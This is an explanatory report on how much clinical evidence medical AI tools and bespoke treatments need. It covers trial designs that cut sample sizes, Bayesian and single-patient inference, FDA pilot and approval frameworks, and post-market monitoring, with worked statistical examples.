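Prediction-powered inference uses AI to estimate outcomes after treatment, then corrects the estimates using a smaller number of true outcomes. Suppose a trial group has 10,000 patients and an AI scans all their notes for complications. Doctors check a random 1,000 of these patients. The AI flags complications in 5.2% of them and the doctors find complications in 4.0%, so the AI overstates the rate by 1.2 percentage points. If it flags 5.0% of the other 9,000, the corrected estimate is 3.8%.

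The general version gives the predictions a weight λ. With n checked and N unchecked patients, true outcomes Y and predictions Ŷ, the estimate has the variance

λ² × Var(Ŷ) / N + Var(Y − λŶ) / n

as *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes. At the best λ, this is 1 − ρ²N/(N + n) times the variance from the checked patients alone. In the example, a correlation of 0.8 would make the 1,000 checks worth about 2,400. A correlation of 0.3 would make them worth about 1,090.

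In Penda's earlier study of AI Consult, physicians rated notes from about one visit in seven, and GPT-4.1 could have rated the other 34,000. But the physicians barely agreed with each other, so GPT-4.1's ratings probably wouldn't have correlated strongly with theirs. If the correlation had been 0.3, the 34,000 extra ratings would have added only as much precision as about 8% more physician ratings.

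The method reduces the number of outcomes researchers have to check, but the trial still has to treat the other 9,000 patients. Researchers also have to check a sample of outcomes in each group, because a tool that changes how clinicians write notes can change the AI's errors. Predictions that use only data from before treatment cannot reflect the treatment's effect, so with them the method does no more than the adjustment in the previous section.

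### Running the trial inside routine care

Trials cost less per patient when the hospital's record system automates many of the steps. In PRECISE, the system checks eligibility, runs the algorithm, randomises patients and shows the alert. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a London trial that also used the record system to obtain consent and collect outcomes, without a dedicated research team, although it tested fluid restriction in heart failure rather than an AI tool. In *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert*, a hidden alert randomises people with a positive blood test for autoimmune disease, at an expected rate of at least 2,000 a year. These methods don't reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but they can make a large trial affordable.

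Automation can fail without anyone noticing. Before PRECISE began, the team compared the software's classifications with its own for 25 patients. Four of them had missing vital signs, and the system had filled in zeros and classified them anyway. After the team fixed this, the classifications matched for all of the next 25 patients.

Protocols are also harder to follow in routine care. The Kenyan trial ran inside the clinics' record system and had 876 protocol deviations, equal to 8.3% of recruited visits. In 570, the patient saw a clinical officer who had not consented to take part, and in 306 the patient saw more than one officer. The team dropped 254 visits from the main analysis because it could not be sure which care the patient had received.

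When researchers have to randomise whole hospitals, they can reduce the number of patients by having each hospital alternate between using the tool and not using it. Each hospital then acts as its own comparison, so lasting differences between hospitals cancel out. The design effect becomes roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ICC − m × r

where m is the number of patients per hospital per period, and r is the correlation between patients of the same hospital in different periods. With 2,500 patients a month, an ICC of 0.0056 and an r of 0.005, the design effect is about 2.5. Without the last term it would be 15.

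*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for such a trial, SAMURAI-fracture, which began recruiting in January 2026. The trial groups emergency departments and minor injury units in southern England into three clusters. Each cluster switches an AI that marks fractures on X-rays on or off every month for six months. The software version stays fixed. Without switching, the trial would have compared two clusters with one.

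The team aims for 45,000 patients to detect a fall in unnecessary healthcare contacts from 5.5% to 4.0%. About 6,300 would be enough if patients' outcomes were independent, so the plan allows for a design effect of about seven.

Clinicians may learn from the AI and read X-rays better during the months without it, which would hide part of the benefit. The team's statistical model includes a term for this carry-over. Another weakness is that the trial checks the first diagnosis against the radiology report, and the radiologists who write it can see the AI's marks. If the AI misses a fracture and the radiologist follows it, the trial may not count the miss unless the patient returns.

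### Stopping early

A trial can also need fewer patients if it stops once the answer is clear. However, checking the results five times at the usual cut-off would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* therefore stresses that investigators should write the stopping rules into the protocol before the trial starts and test them with simulations.

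One common rule allows a single check at the halfway point and stops the trial only if the difference exceeds about 2.8 standard errors. If the tool works as well as planned, a trial with 80% power would stop there about one time in five, saving about 10% of patients on average. If the tool works twice as well as planned, the trial would stop there nearly nine times in ten. However, if the true effect is the planned one, a trial that stops halfway will have overestimated the benefit by at least 40%.

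Some trials use Bayesian rules to stop once the data favour one hypothesis strongly enough. *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* reports a trial of a digital treatment, not AI, in British healthcare staff. The trial planned for 150 participants, but a monitoring committee could recommend stopping if the results were more than 20 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

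Investigators can also revise the size of a trial partway through. Elzner and colleagues re-estimate the overall success rate without looking at which group did better, then recalculate how many patients they need. In simulations this kept the power at its target, while trials of fixed size had too much or too little. The recalculation does not adjust for a smaller effect than planned, and a smaller effect was part of the Kenyan trial's problem.

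### Counting several outcomes together

A composite endpoint counts patients who have any of several events. More patients have at least one of these events than have any particular one, so the trial can be smaller. In Kenya, a trial would need about 60,000 patients per group to detect a 25% relative reduction in deaths and hospital admissions. It would need about 10,800 per group to detect the same relative reduction in treatment failure, a composite endpoint that occurs in 2% of patients. Neither figure allows for clustering.

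In a composite outcome, common, minor events can hide changes in rare, serious ones. SAMURAI-fracture's composite combines unnecessary clinic visits by patients without a fracture with repeat contacts for fractures that staff missed. In a hypothetical example, the AI cuts the first from 4% to 2% but raises the second from 1.5% to 2%. The composite falls from 5.5% to 4.0%, the improvement the trial is designed to detect, even though staff missed fractures in a third more patients.

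## What can be concluded from only a handful of patients?

Even the most efficient of these trials needs dozens of events, and some diseases have too few patients to produce that many. Doctors who treat such diseases, or who choose a treatment for one person, have to judge from a few cases whether the treatment worked.

### Two patients and an AI's suggestion

In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere described a man with idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, a rare disorder in which an overactive immune system damages the organs. Every known treatment had failed him, and he was entering hospice care. A machine-learning tool had searched about 4,000 existing medicines, and according to Penn Today, its top new prediction was adalimumab, an arthritis drug that blocks an immune signal called TNF. Global Genes' *Every Cure Says First Life Saved with AI-Discovered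 Repurposed Medicine* reports that his organs regained function within days after he took it. He had been in remission for almost two years when The ASCO Post covered the case.

The drug probably did help him, because a patient that ill rarely recovers within days without help. But the disease comes in flares, and doctors tend to try a new drug when a patient is at their worst, which is also when a flare is most likely to ease.

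The AI's contribution is harder to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the match scored 0.83 out of a maximum of 0.99, close to the known treatments' scores of 0.87 and 0.89. The score reflects how much data a drug and a disease have in common, not the probability that the drug will work. The researchers also had laboratory evidence pointing to TNF. Inside Precision Medicine reports that 43% of immune cells of a certain type produced TNF in patients with a severe form of the disease, compared with 17% in healthy people.

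Newser's *The Disease Was About to Kill Him. AI Intervened* describes a second patient, Coates, who took a mix of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids suggested by AI. He improved within a week, had a transplant four months later and is in remission. Because he received several drugs and a transplant, nobody can tell which of them he needed.

Every Cure, the non-profit behind this work, compares 4,000 drugs with 18,500 diseases, or 74 million pairs. If one pair in 10,000 scored highly by coincidence, there would be 7,400 false leads. Patients who try a suggestion and don't recover seldom make the news. Suppose doctors try 20 useless suggestions, each on a different patient with a 10% chance of improving anyway. There is an 88% chance that at least one patient improves. To judge the AI, researchers would need to know what happened to everyone who took a drug it suggested.

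### Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug in an ordinary trial

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that its drug rentosertib blocks and to design the drug. Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) describes the resulting loss of lung function as continuous and irreversible. About 5 million people have the disease, so a conventional trial was possible. According to BiopharmaTrend, investigators at 22 Chinese sites randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving the placebo or which dose the others were receiving.

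The trial mainly checked safety, and AJMC reports similar rates of side effects in all four groups. The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 ml in the highest-dose group (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (a fall of 116.1 ml to a rise of 75.6 ml).

The difference between the groups is 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two published intervals gives an interval for this difference from about 10 ml in the placebo's favour to about 250 ml in the drug's, so the trial does not quite rule out the possibility that the drug has no effect. Lung capacity is also a surrogate endpoint, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

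We could have learned almost nothing from one patient here, because results in the placebo group varied so much that we would expect about a quarter of those patients to gain as much as the average patient on the drug.

A trial of moderate size could confirm the result, because every patient contributes a measurement. If the true gain is 119 ml, about 40 patients per group would give 80% power, and if it is half that, about 150 would. Insilico began a similar small trial in the United States, and AJMC notes that longer and larger trials are still needed. The investigators wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug discovered with AI had yet made it through clinical testing.

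### What makes a single case convincing?

Doctors did not need a large trial to see that insulin worked. Children with type 1 diabetes almost always died without it, their blood sugar fell within hours of an injection, and it rose again when the injections stopped. A predictable disease course, a large and rapid effect, and a return of symptoms when treatment stops each make it less likely that a patient improved by coincidence.

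A predictable disease course matters because it lets doctors estimate what would have happened to a patient without treatment, which nobody can observe. Suppose doctors think a drug has a 10% chance of being effective, and that an effective drug would make 80% of patients better. One patient takes it and recovers. If 1% of such patients recover without treatment, the probability that the drug is effective rises to 90%. If 30% do, it rises only to 23%.

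The Castleman patient recovered rapidly and substantially from an illness that was probably about to kill him. His doctors could not check whether the disease would return without the drug, because stopping it might have been fatal.

### N-of-1 trials

When it is safe to stop a drug, doctors can run a randomised trial in one person, known as an N-of-1 trial. The patient takes the drug for a few weeks and a placebo for a few weeks, in random order and without knowing which is which, then repeats the pair several times. If the drug does nothing, the chance that the patient feels better on it in every pair is one in eight with three pairs and one in 32 with five.

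The placebo matters because expectations can also cause symptoms. The SAMSON trial, published in 2020, enrolled 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Over 12 months, each took a statin for four months, a placebo for four and nothing for four. Symptoms were much worse with the statin than with no tablets, but about 90% of the increase also occurred with the placebo. Stopping and restarting the statin without a placebo would have made the drug appear to cause the symptoms.

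N-of-1 trials suit long-lasting, fairly stable conditions and treatments that start and stop working quickly. They cannot test a permanent change such as gene editing, or a drug for someone who might die during a placebo period. They are also impractical for drugs that wear off slowly. The body takes about two weeks to clear half a dose of adalimumab, so each switch to placebo would require a wait of roughly two months for most of the drug to clear.

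### Starting from a prior belief

Suppose four patients with a rare disease take a new drug and three respond. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which sets out how plausible each possible response rate was before the trial, and updates it with the results. For yes-or-no outcomes, the prior can be written as a imaginary responders and b imaginary non-responders:

estimated response rate = (a + responders) / (a + b + patients)

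A flat prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the data. With three successes in four patients, the estimated rate is (1 + 3) / (2 + 4), or 67%, and the 95% interval runs from 28% to 95%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is in that range.

| Prior | Imaginary responders and non-responders | Estimate after 3 of 4 respond | 95% interval | Probability that the rate is above 30% |
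|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 2 and 8 | 36% | 14% to 61% | 65% |
| Flat | 1 and 1 | 67% | 28% to 95% | 97% |
| Optimistic | 8 and 2 | 79% | 55% to 95% | More than 99.9% |

Every row uses the same four real patients, so most of the difference between the estimates comes from opinion. With 40 patients, 30 of whom responded, the three estimates would be 64%, 74% and 76%.

The choice of prior can also decide whether a trial succeeds. Suppose 30% of patients improve without the drug, and investigators will declare success if there is at least a 95% probability that the drug's response rate is above 30%. With the sceptical prior, the drug fails even if all four patients respond. With the flat prior, three responses are enough, and a useless drug would pass about 8% of the time. With the optimistic prior, the drug passes even if nobody responds.

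Investigators can find such problems before the trial by simulating how often their rule would approve a useless drug. The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, covers success criteria, error rates and the use of data from earlier trials when the main analysis of a drug trial is Bayesian. The FDA expects these methods to be especially useful for rare and childhood diseases. Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026) notes that companies should fix their priors, success criteria and simulations in advance. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, advises companies that they have to justify each of these choices.

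### Borrowing from related patients

A prior can come from patient data instead of opinion. Suppose 28 of 40 patients (70%) with one mutation responded to a drug, and then one of four patients with a different mutation in the same gene responds. Investigators can ignore the first group, count it in full, or count each of its patients as, say, a quarter of a patient.

| Use of the first group | Estimated response rate in the second group | 95% interval |
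|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 33% | 5% to 72% |
| Counted as a quarter | 56% | 32% to 79% |
| Counted in full | 65% | 51% to 78% |

If the drug works equally well for both mutations, the second group's poor result was due to chance, and borrowing corrects for it. If the true rate in the second group is 25%, both intervals that borrow exclude it, and doctors would keep giving these patients a drug that doesn't work for most of them. The narrower interval looks more precise in either case.

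Some Bayesian models borrow less information between groups when the groups' results differ. But if the true response rate is 70%, a group of four patients will have at most one responder about 8% of the time, so four patients provide little evidence of whether the groups differ. The decision to borrow therefore depends mainly on biological evidence that the mutations cause disease in the same way.

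### Comparing with patients from the past

Investigators can also compare treated patients with similar untreated people from registries or older studies, known as external controls. Suppose eight of ten treated children are alive after two years. If 40% of children in an old registry survived that long, the chance of at least eight survivors if the treatment did nothing is about 1%. But if nursing and nutrition have improved so much that 65% would now survive untreated, the chance is 26%.

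Immortal time bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. If a personalised drug takes six months to manufacture, only children who live that long receive it, so investigators should compare each treated child only with registry patients who were alive and equally ill at the age when that child was treated.

Doctors may also diagnose milder cases today than they did when the registry began. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (2026) asked the FDA to specify that data on untreated patients should be contemporary.

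### The FDA's position on personalised treatments

In 2025 doctors treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor made for him alone. He had carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 deficiency, an inherited disease that lets toxic ammonia build up in the blood. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia. AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025) describes how Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then two of the FDA's leaders, used the case to propose approving such treatments based on a plausible mechanism.

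The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft issued in February, asks developers for five things:

- a specific abnormality with a clear link to the disease
- a treatment aimed at that abnormality or its immediate effects
- good data on how the disease progresses without treatment
- confirmation that the treatment hit its target
- an improvement in patients' outcomes or in the course of the disease

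One well-controlled study can be enough if other evidence, such as laboratory data, supports it. The study may compare patients with their own condition before treatment if the effect is dramatic, rapid and unlikely without treatment. For slowly progressing diseases, the agency will probably want strong data from untreated patients. BioSpace reports that the framework uses existing approval routes and does not create a new one.

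The Castleman case would not fit the framework because the disease was idiopathic, meaning its cause is unknown. Adalimumab was already on the market, so the patient's doctors could prescribe it without a new approval. The framework covers treatments, not the AI that suggests them.

Even a convincing recovery is weak evidence of safety. If four patients have no serious side effects, the true rate could still be as high as 53%. The draft allows approval with limited safety data and says the agency will probably require more afterwards.

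The draft drew 154 comments, according to RAPS. The industry asked for more clarity on how the framework would work, and several groups wanted it to cover diseases that are less rare. BioSpace reports that companies are unsure whether the agency will accept external controls, after it rejected several prominent applications that relied on them. Friends of Cancer Research reports that patient groups worry the framework favours drugs that produce dramatic recoveries over drugs that slow a disease. This bias is partly unavoidable, because in a few patients a slower decline is much harder to tell apart from ordinary variation.

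Prasad and Makary had both left the FDA by the end of May 2026, but the agency has continued its work on rare diseases. On 14 October the FDA (2026) announced an initiative to develop a new framework for rare-disease drugs, starting with a public meeting. Later that month it published the draft *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, which was open for comment until 27 November.

MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* (2026) explains that the October draft would let one licence cover several versions of a gene-editing treatment, each matched to a different mutation in the same gene. A developer could add a version without a new clinical trial if existing patients' results and laboratory tests supported it, but would have to check each version for unintended edits. This approach borrows evidence from related patients and may include no patients from the new group. It will mislead if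 laboratory tests miss a difference that matters in people, and MichBio notes that the draft does not establish that laboratory findings predict patient outcomes.

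## How much evidence should be required before use?

The FDA may accept limited data on personalised treatments because so few patients could join a trial. Most AI devices are for common conditions, where larger trials are possible, but the agency still rarely asks for proof that patients do better.

### What the FDA asks for

A manufacturer that uses the 510(k) route names an older device, the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective. For software that reads scans, the evidence is usually its accuracy on stored images. If the predicate reached the market on its accuracy, the new device can too, and a later device can then name the new one as its predicate. No manufacturer in this chain has to show that finding the abnormality helped a patient. Small losses in accuracy can also add up. If each device misses one more cancer in 100 than the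 one before, the fifth misses four more in 100 than the first.

Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers who found only three devices with a patient-outcome trial, calls FDA clearance "the beginning of due diligence, not the end" in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Abulibdeh and colleagues partly blame financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at many hospitals for the shortage of these trials. A company that pays for an outcome trial risks a disappointing result, while its competitors can sell similar products without running one.

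The FDA is considering changes. In September 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is not guidance and contains 26 questions from the FDA on subjects such as risk and monitoring. Neither document changes what a manufacturer must submit.

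### Using a device while collecting the evidence

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets patients use digital health devices that the agency has not authorised. A manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain rules, including the need for authorisation before sale. In return, the manufacturer collects and reports data on how the device performs. Patients have to consent after learning that the device is in a pilot, as CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* explains. (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.)

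The FDA plans to choose up to 40 participants for its pilot and had chosen four by 21 August 2026, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Dexcom combines glucose readings with AI advice, Cadence helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs, SonderMind offers an app for depression and anxiety, and Limbic provides talking therapy through an AI voice agent. The FDA states on its pilot page that it has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices are effective for these uses.

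Patients use TEMPO devices within ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model that began on 5 July 2026. Under CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, an organisation can earn up to $360 in the first year for each patient with high blood pressure. CMS holds back half of its share until the year ends. The organisation earns full payment only if at least half of its patients meet every target for their condition, such as an upper blood pressure reading below 130 or at least 15 points lower than at the start. Patients who drop out count as failures, so an organisation cannot improve its score by losing track of them.

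*New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that CMS accepted 160 organisations for the launch of its ACCESS model and that private insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar payments. CMS will add heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco in spring 2027, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026).

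These payers are accepting surrogate endpoints for much of the model, using blood pressure, weight, cholesterol and blood sugar in place of strokes and heart attacks. The targets for pain, depression and anxiety are closer to clinical benefit because they are based on patients' reports of how they feel.

Meeting a target does not show that the organisation's care caused the improvement, since many patients would improve anyway. CMS also lets organisations submit final measurements up to 90 days before the end of the year for the heart and metabolic conditions, and up to 180 days before for the others. The success still counts if the patient later gets worse. Suppose a patient's blood pressure varies so much that any one reading has a 40% chance of meeting the target. An organisation that takes three readings and submits the best one has a 78% chance of success.

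The model has a safeguard that few similar schemes have. CMS may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group, whose members keep their usual Medicare care. Comparing the two groups could show whether ACCESS helps overall, but probably not whether one device does. Suppose 2,000 people apply to one organisation, CMS assigns 100 of them to the control group, and 45% of that group meet the targets. The comparison would have 80% power to detect a benefit only if about 59% of the organisation's patients met the targets. CMS would also need to measure the control group's blood pressure and symptoms, even though its members never join a participating organisation.

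Organisations could submit the first final measurements for pain, depression and anxiety around 6 January 2027, and those for the heart and metabolic conditions in April. ACCESS therefore has no final results yet, including for the TEMPO devices that patients use within it.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to buy, runs a third scheme, early value assessment. NICE reviews a promising product on limited evidence and can recommend its use while hospitals collect specified missing data. Unlike TEMPO devices, the product still needs ordinary regulatory approval. In 2023, NICE restricted AI that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays to research, but in early 2025 it allowed urgent care departments to use four AI products that detect fractures, provided that further evidence was collected. SAMURAI-fracture, the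 trial in southern England that switches such software on and off each month, could supply some of that evidence.

### Should a trial come first?

Khan, Sauve and colleagues argue in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that randomised trials are essential for software that decides which scans a doctor needs to look at, because an error could stop patients from getting care. They consider a trial unnecessary for INTERNIST-1, an early diagnostic program that did the literature search a doctor would otherwise have done. That exemption is hard to apply, because advice alone can change care. In the sepsis experiment, American physicians avoided good treatments when the AI wrongly told them to.

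Running the trial early is also more practical, because once most hospitals have a tool, doctors may be unwilling to withhold it from a comparison group, even if nobody has shown that it works.

The main argument against waiting is that delay can lead to preventable deaths. If the death rates in the Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial are right, the alerts prevented about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. A hospital with 10,000 such patients a year that waited three years for a second trial would have about 210 deaths that the alerts could have prevented. But the same argument could have been made for the drugs that suppressed abnormal heartbeats, which caused about 47 extra deaths per 1,000 patients within ten months.

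Ross Harper, who runs Limbic, told Fierce Healthcare (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*) that existing rules predate generative AI and that the FDA's flexibility lets companies use the technology responsibly. Limbic stands to gain access to a very large market. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have asked for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests a middle course, in which the evidence required depends on the risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid that rates software by how independently it acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the FDA leaves open which generative AI functions count as medical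 devices, so some tools might never be rated this way.

Scaling evidence to risk makes sense, but the number of people who use a tool matters as well as the severity of its errors. An error that harms one patient in 10,000 is a small risk in one clinic, but it causes 1,000 injuries if ten million people use the tool. The grid also covers only wrong outputs, but a correct output can still lead to useless treatment.

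Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose judging the strength of the evidence separately from the severity of the consequences. They would allow people to rely on a tool only for the claim, patients and setting that the evidence covers. For instance, good accuracy data on eye photographs support the claim that software can detect diabetic eye disease, but do not show that it can guide referrals at a particular clinic.

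Hellmeier and colleagues argued for local testing after reviewing how poorly some models perform when moved from one hospital to another. Local testing can catch a model that fails on a hospital's own patients, but one hospital will rarely have enough events to show that a model improves outcomes. Cajas Ordóñez advises practices to ask sellers for the trial's registration number and primary endpoint, and to ask whether its patients resemble their own and who was excluded. Of the cardiovascular trials, 42% excluded pregnant patients.

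### Would 500 and then 2,000 patients be enough?

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose gathering evidence in three stages. Before clearance, manufacturers would test a device on existing data from varied patients. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in normal working conditions. After clearance, they would run an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, with subgroup analyses chosen in advance.

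A study of 500 patients can estimate how often clinicians act on the tool's output to within about five percentage points. This would show whether staff ignore the tool and help plan the later trial. The study would measure accuracy less precisely. If 5% of the patients have the disease, there are only 25 cases, and a tool that finds 23 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 75% to 98%. Even if no patients are harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 0.6%.

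The table shows what a trial of 2,000 patients, split equally into two groups, can detect with 80% power.

| Bad outcomes without the tool | Rate the tool must achieve | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.4% | 19% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 35% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 92% |

If 5% of patients normally die, a trial of 2,000 patients would have 80% power only if the tool nearly halved deaths. The Taiwanese trial, with almost 16,000 patients, found a reduction of about 17%. If a tool cut deaths from 5% to 4%, a trial of 2,000 would detect the benefit less than one time in five, and reaching 80% power would take about 13,500 patients. Randomising clinicians instead of patients would raise that number.

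A trial this small also provides little reassurance about harm. If 50 of the 1,000 patients in each group died, the confidence interval would run from 19 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 19 more. In a subgroup with a fifth of the patients, the death rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.5% for the trial to detect the drop reliably.

Two thousand patients could be enough for outcomes that are common or that every patient can report, such as pain. The proposed minimum would also improve greatly on current practice, since 25 of the 34 registered trials had 500 patients or fewer. But a single minimum suits some devices badly. Testing each of the 1,354 devices without a patient-outcome trial on 2,000 people would take 2.7 million participants, many of them for tools that are not expected to save lives, such as bone-age software. Regulators could instead ask each manufacturer to state the smallest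 benefit worth having and calculate the trial size from that.

### When is a study worth the wait?

Value-of-information analysis compares the expected results of deciding now and deciding after a study. Suppose a group of hospitals will treat 100,000 patients over the next five years, 20,000 a year, and about 5% of such patients normally die. The hospitals believe there is a 70% chance that a tool prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients and a 30% chance that it causes 5 more per 1,000.

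If they use the tool on everyone now, they can expect to prevent 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 deaths per 1,000, or 550 in all. If they could first find out for certain whether the tool helps, they would use it only if it does, and could expect to prevent 0.7 × 10 = 7 deaths per 1,000, or 700 in all. Any study can therefore be expected to prevent at most 150 more deaths among these patients.

If the hospitals wait a year for somebody else's trial, 80,000 patients remain, and the expected number of deaths prevented is 560. If they instead randomise their own patients during that year, half of those patients get the tool immediately. This prevents an expected 55 deaths during the trial and 560 afterwards, or 615 in total.

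The table repeats the calculation for two other invented tools. It assumes that the trial gives the right answer.

| Tool | Expected deaths prevented if everyone gets it now | After waiting a year for a trial elsewhere | After randomising the first year's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promising:** 70% chance of preventing 10 deaths per 1,000, 30% chance of causing 5 | 550 | 560 | 615 |
| **Low-risk:** 95% chance of preventing 1, 5% chance of causing 0.1 | 95 | 76 | 85 |
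| **Dangerous if wrong:** 50% chance of preventing 10, 50% chance of causing 15 | −250 | 400 | 375 |

Immediate use is best for the low-risk tool. Even a perfect study would prevent at most half a death on average by revealing that the tool was harmful, and the delay would lead to far more deaths. A trial able to detect one fewer death per 1,000 patients would also need about 740,000 patients per group. The dangerous tool needs a study first, because using it immediately would be expected to kill 250 people.

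The benefit of adopting the promising tool now also depends on whether the hospitals can stop using it later. If they can stop after a year should a trial elsewhere show harm, they can expect to prevent 670 deaths. If they have meanwhile got rid of the staff who used to do the work and cannot go back, they can expect to prevent 550. Each hospital therefore does best by using the tool and leaving the trial to others. If they all do that, nobody runs the trial, which is a good reason for a regulator or insurer to organise one.

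The probabilities are judgements, and they can determine which option is expected to prevent more deaths. If the hospitals thought the promising tool had a 40% chance of helping, immediate use would prevent an expected 100 deaths, compared with 330 if the first year were randomised. A manufacturer will usually estimate a higher chance.

With 20,000 patients, the trial would nearly always identify the promising tool's true effect, but with 2,000 it often would not. If the tool were harmful, hospitals would still favour using it after the smaller trial about six times in ten, because they started out optimistic and the trial would seldom change their minds.

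### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring works best for faults in the software and its data. A hospital can quickly notice that alerts have doubled or that a vital sign has stopped arriving. Detecting a drop in accuracy takes longer. If a model's sensitivity for sepsis falls from 90% to 80% at a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month, detecting the fall with 80% power takes about 86 cases, or more than four months, even if staff correctly identify every case the model missed.

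Reports of harm help when somebody can see what went wrong. The FDA collects such reports in its MAUDE database, which anyone can search online, although Abulibdeh's team describe it as closed to clinicians. Its larger weakness is that it contains only problems that people noticed and reported. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the radiologist may never learn that the software was involved. The database also does not show how many patients used a device without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

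Deaths are harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a month and its death rate rises from 5% to 6% after a tool arrives. Staff could detect the rise against the old rate in about four months, but a flu outbreak or a change in referrals could have the same effect. If the hospital randomly chose half its patients to receive the tool, it would need about 16 months to detect the same difference, but it would know the tool was the likely cause.

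Without a comparison group, monitoring can make a good warning system look inaccurate or suggest that a useless one saves lives. Hospitals can compare themselves with others that lack the system, but only until those hospitals adopt it. Switching the system off later may not recreate the old conditions, because staff may be out of practice at working without it.

A hospital can keep a comparison group by withholding the tool from a random 10% of patients for as long as its benefit is in doubt. This takes about 2.8 times as many patients as an equal split to reach the same precision, but 90% of patients get the tool. Another option is to introduce the tool at different sites in random order, though the comparison ends when the last site starts using it.

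Updates also raise the question of how much evidence to require. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that ATA Action, an American telehealth lobby group, supports predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA agrees in advance which changes a manufacturer may make without a new submission. A hospital could randomise patients between the old and new versions at each update and follow up only those for whom the versions disagree. This would show which version is better, but it would miss any harm that both cause equally.
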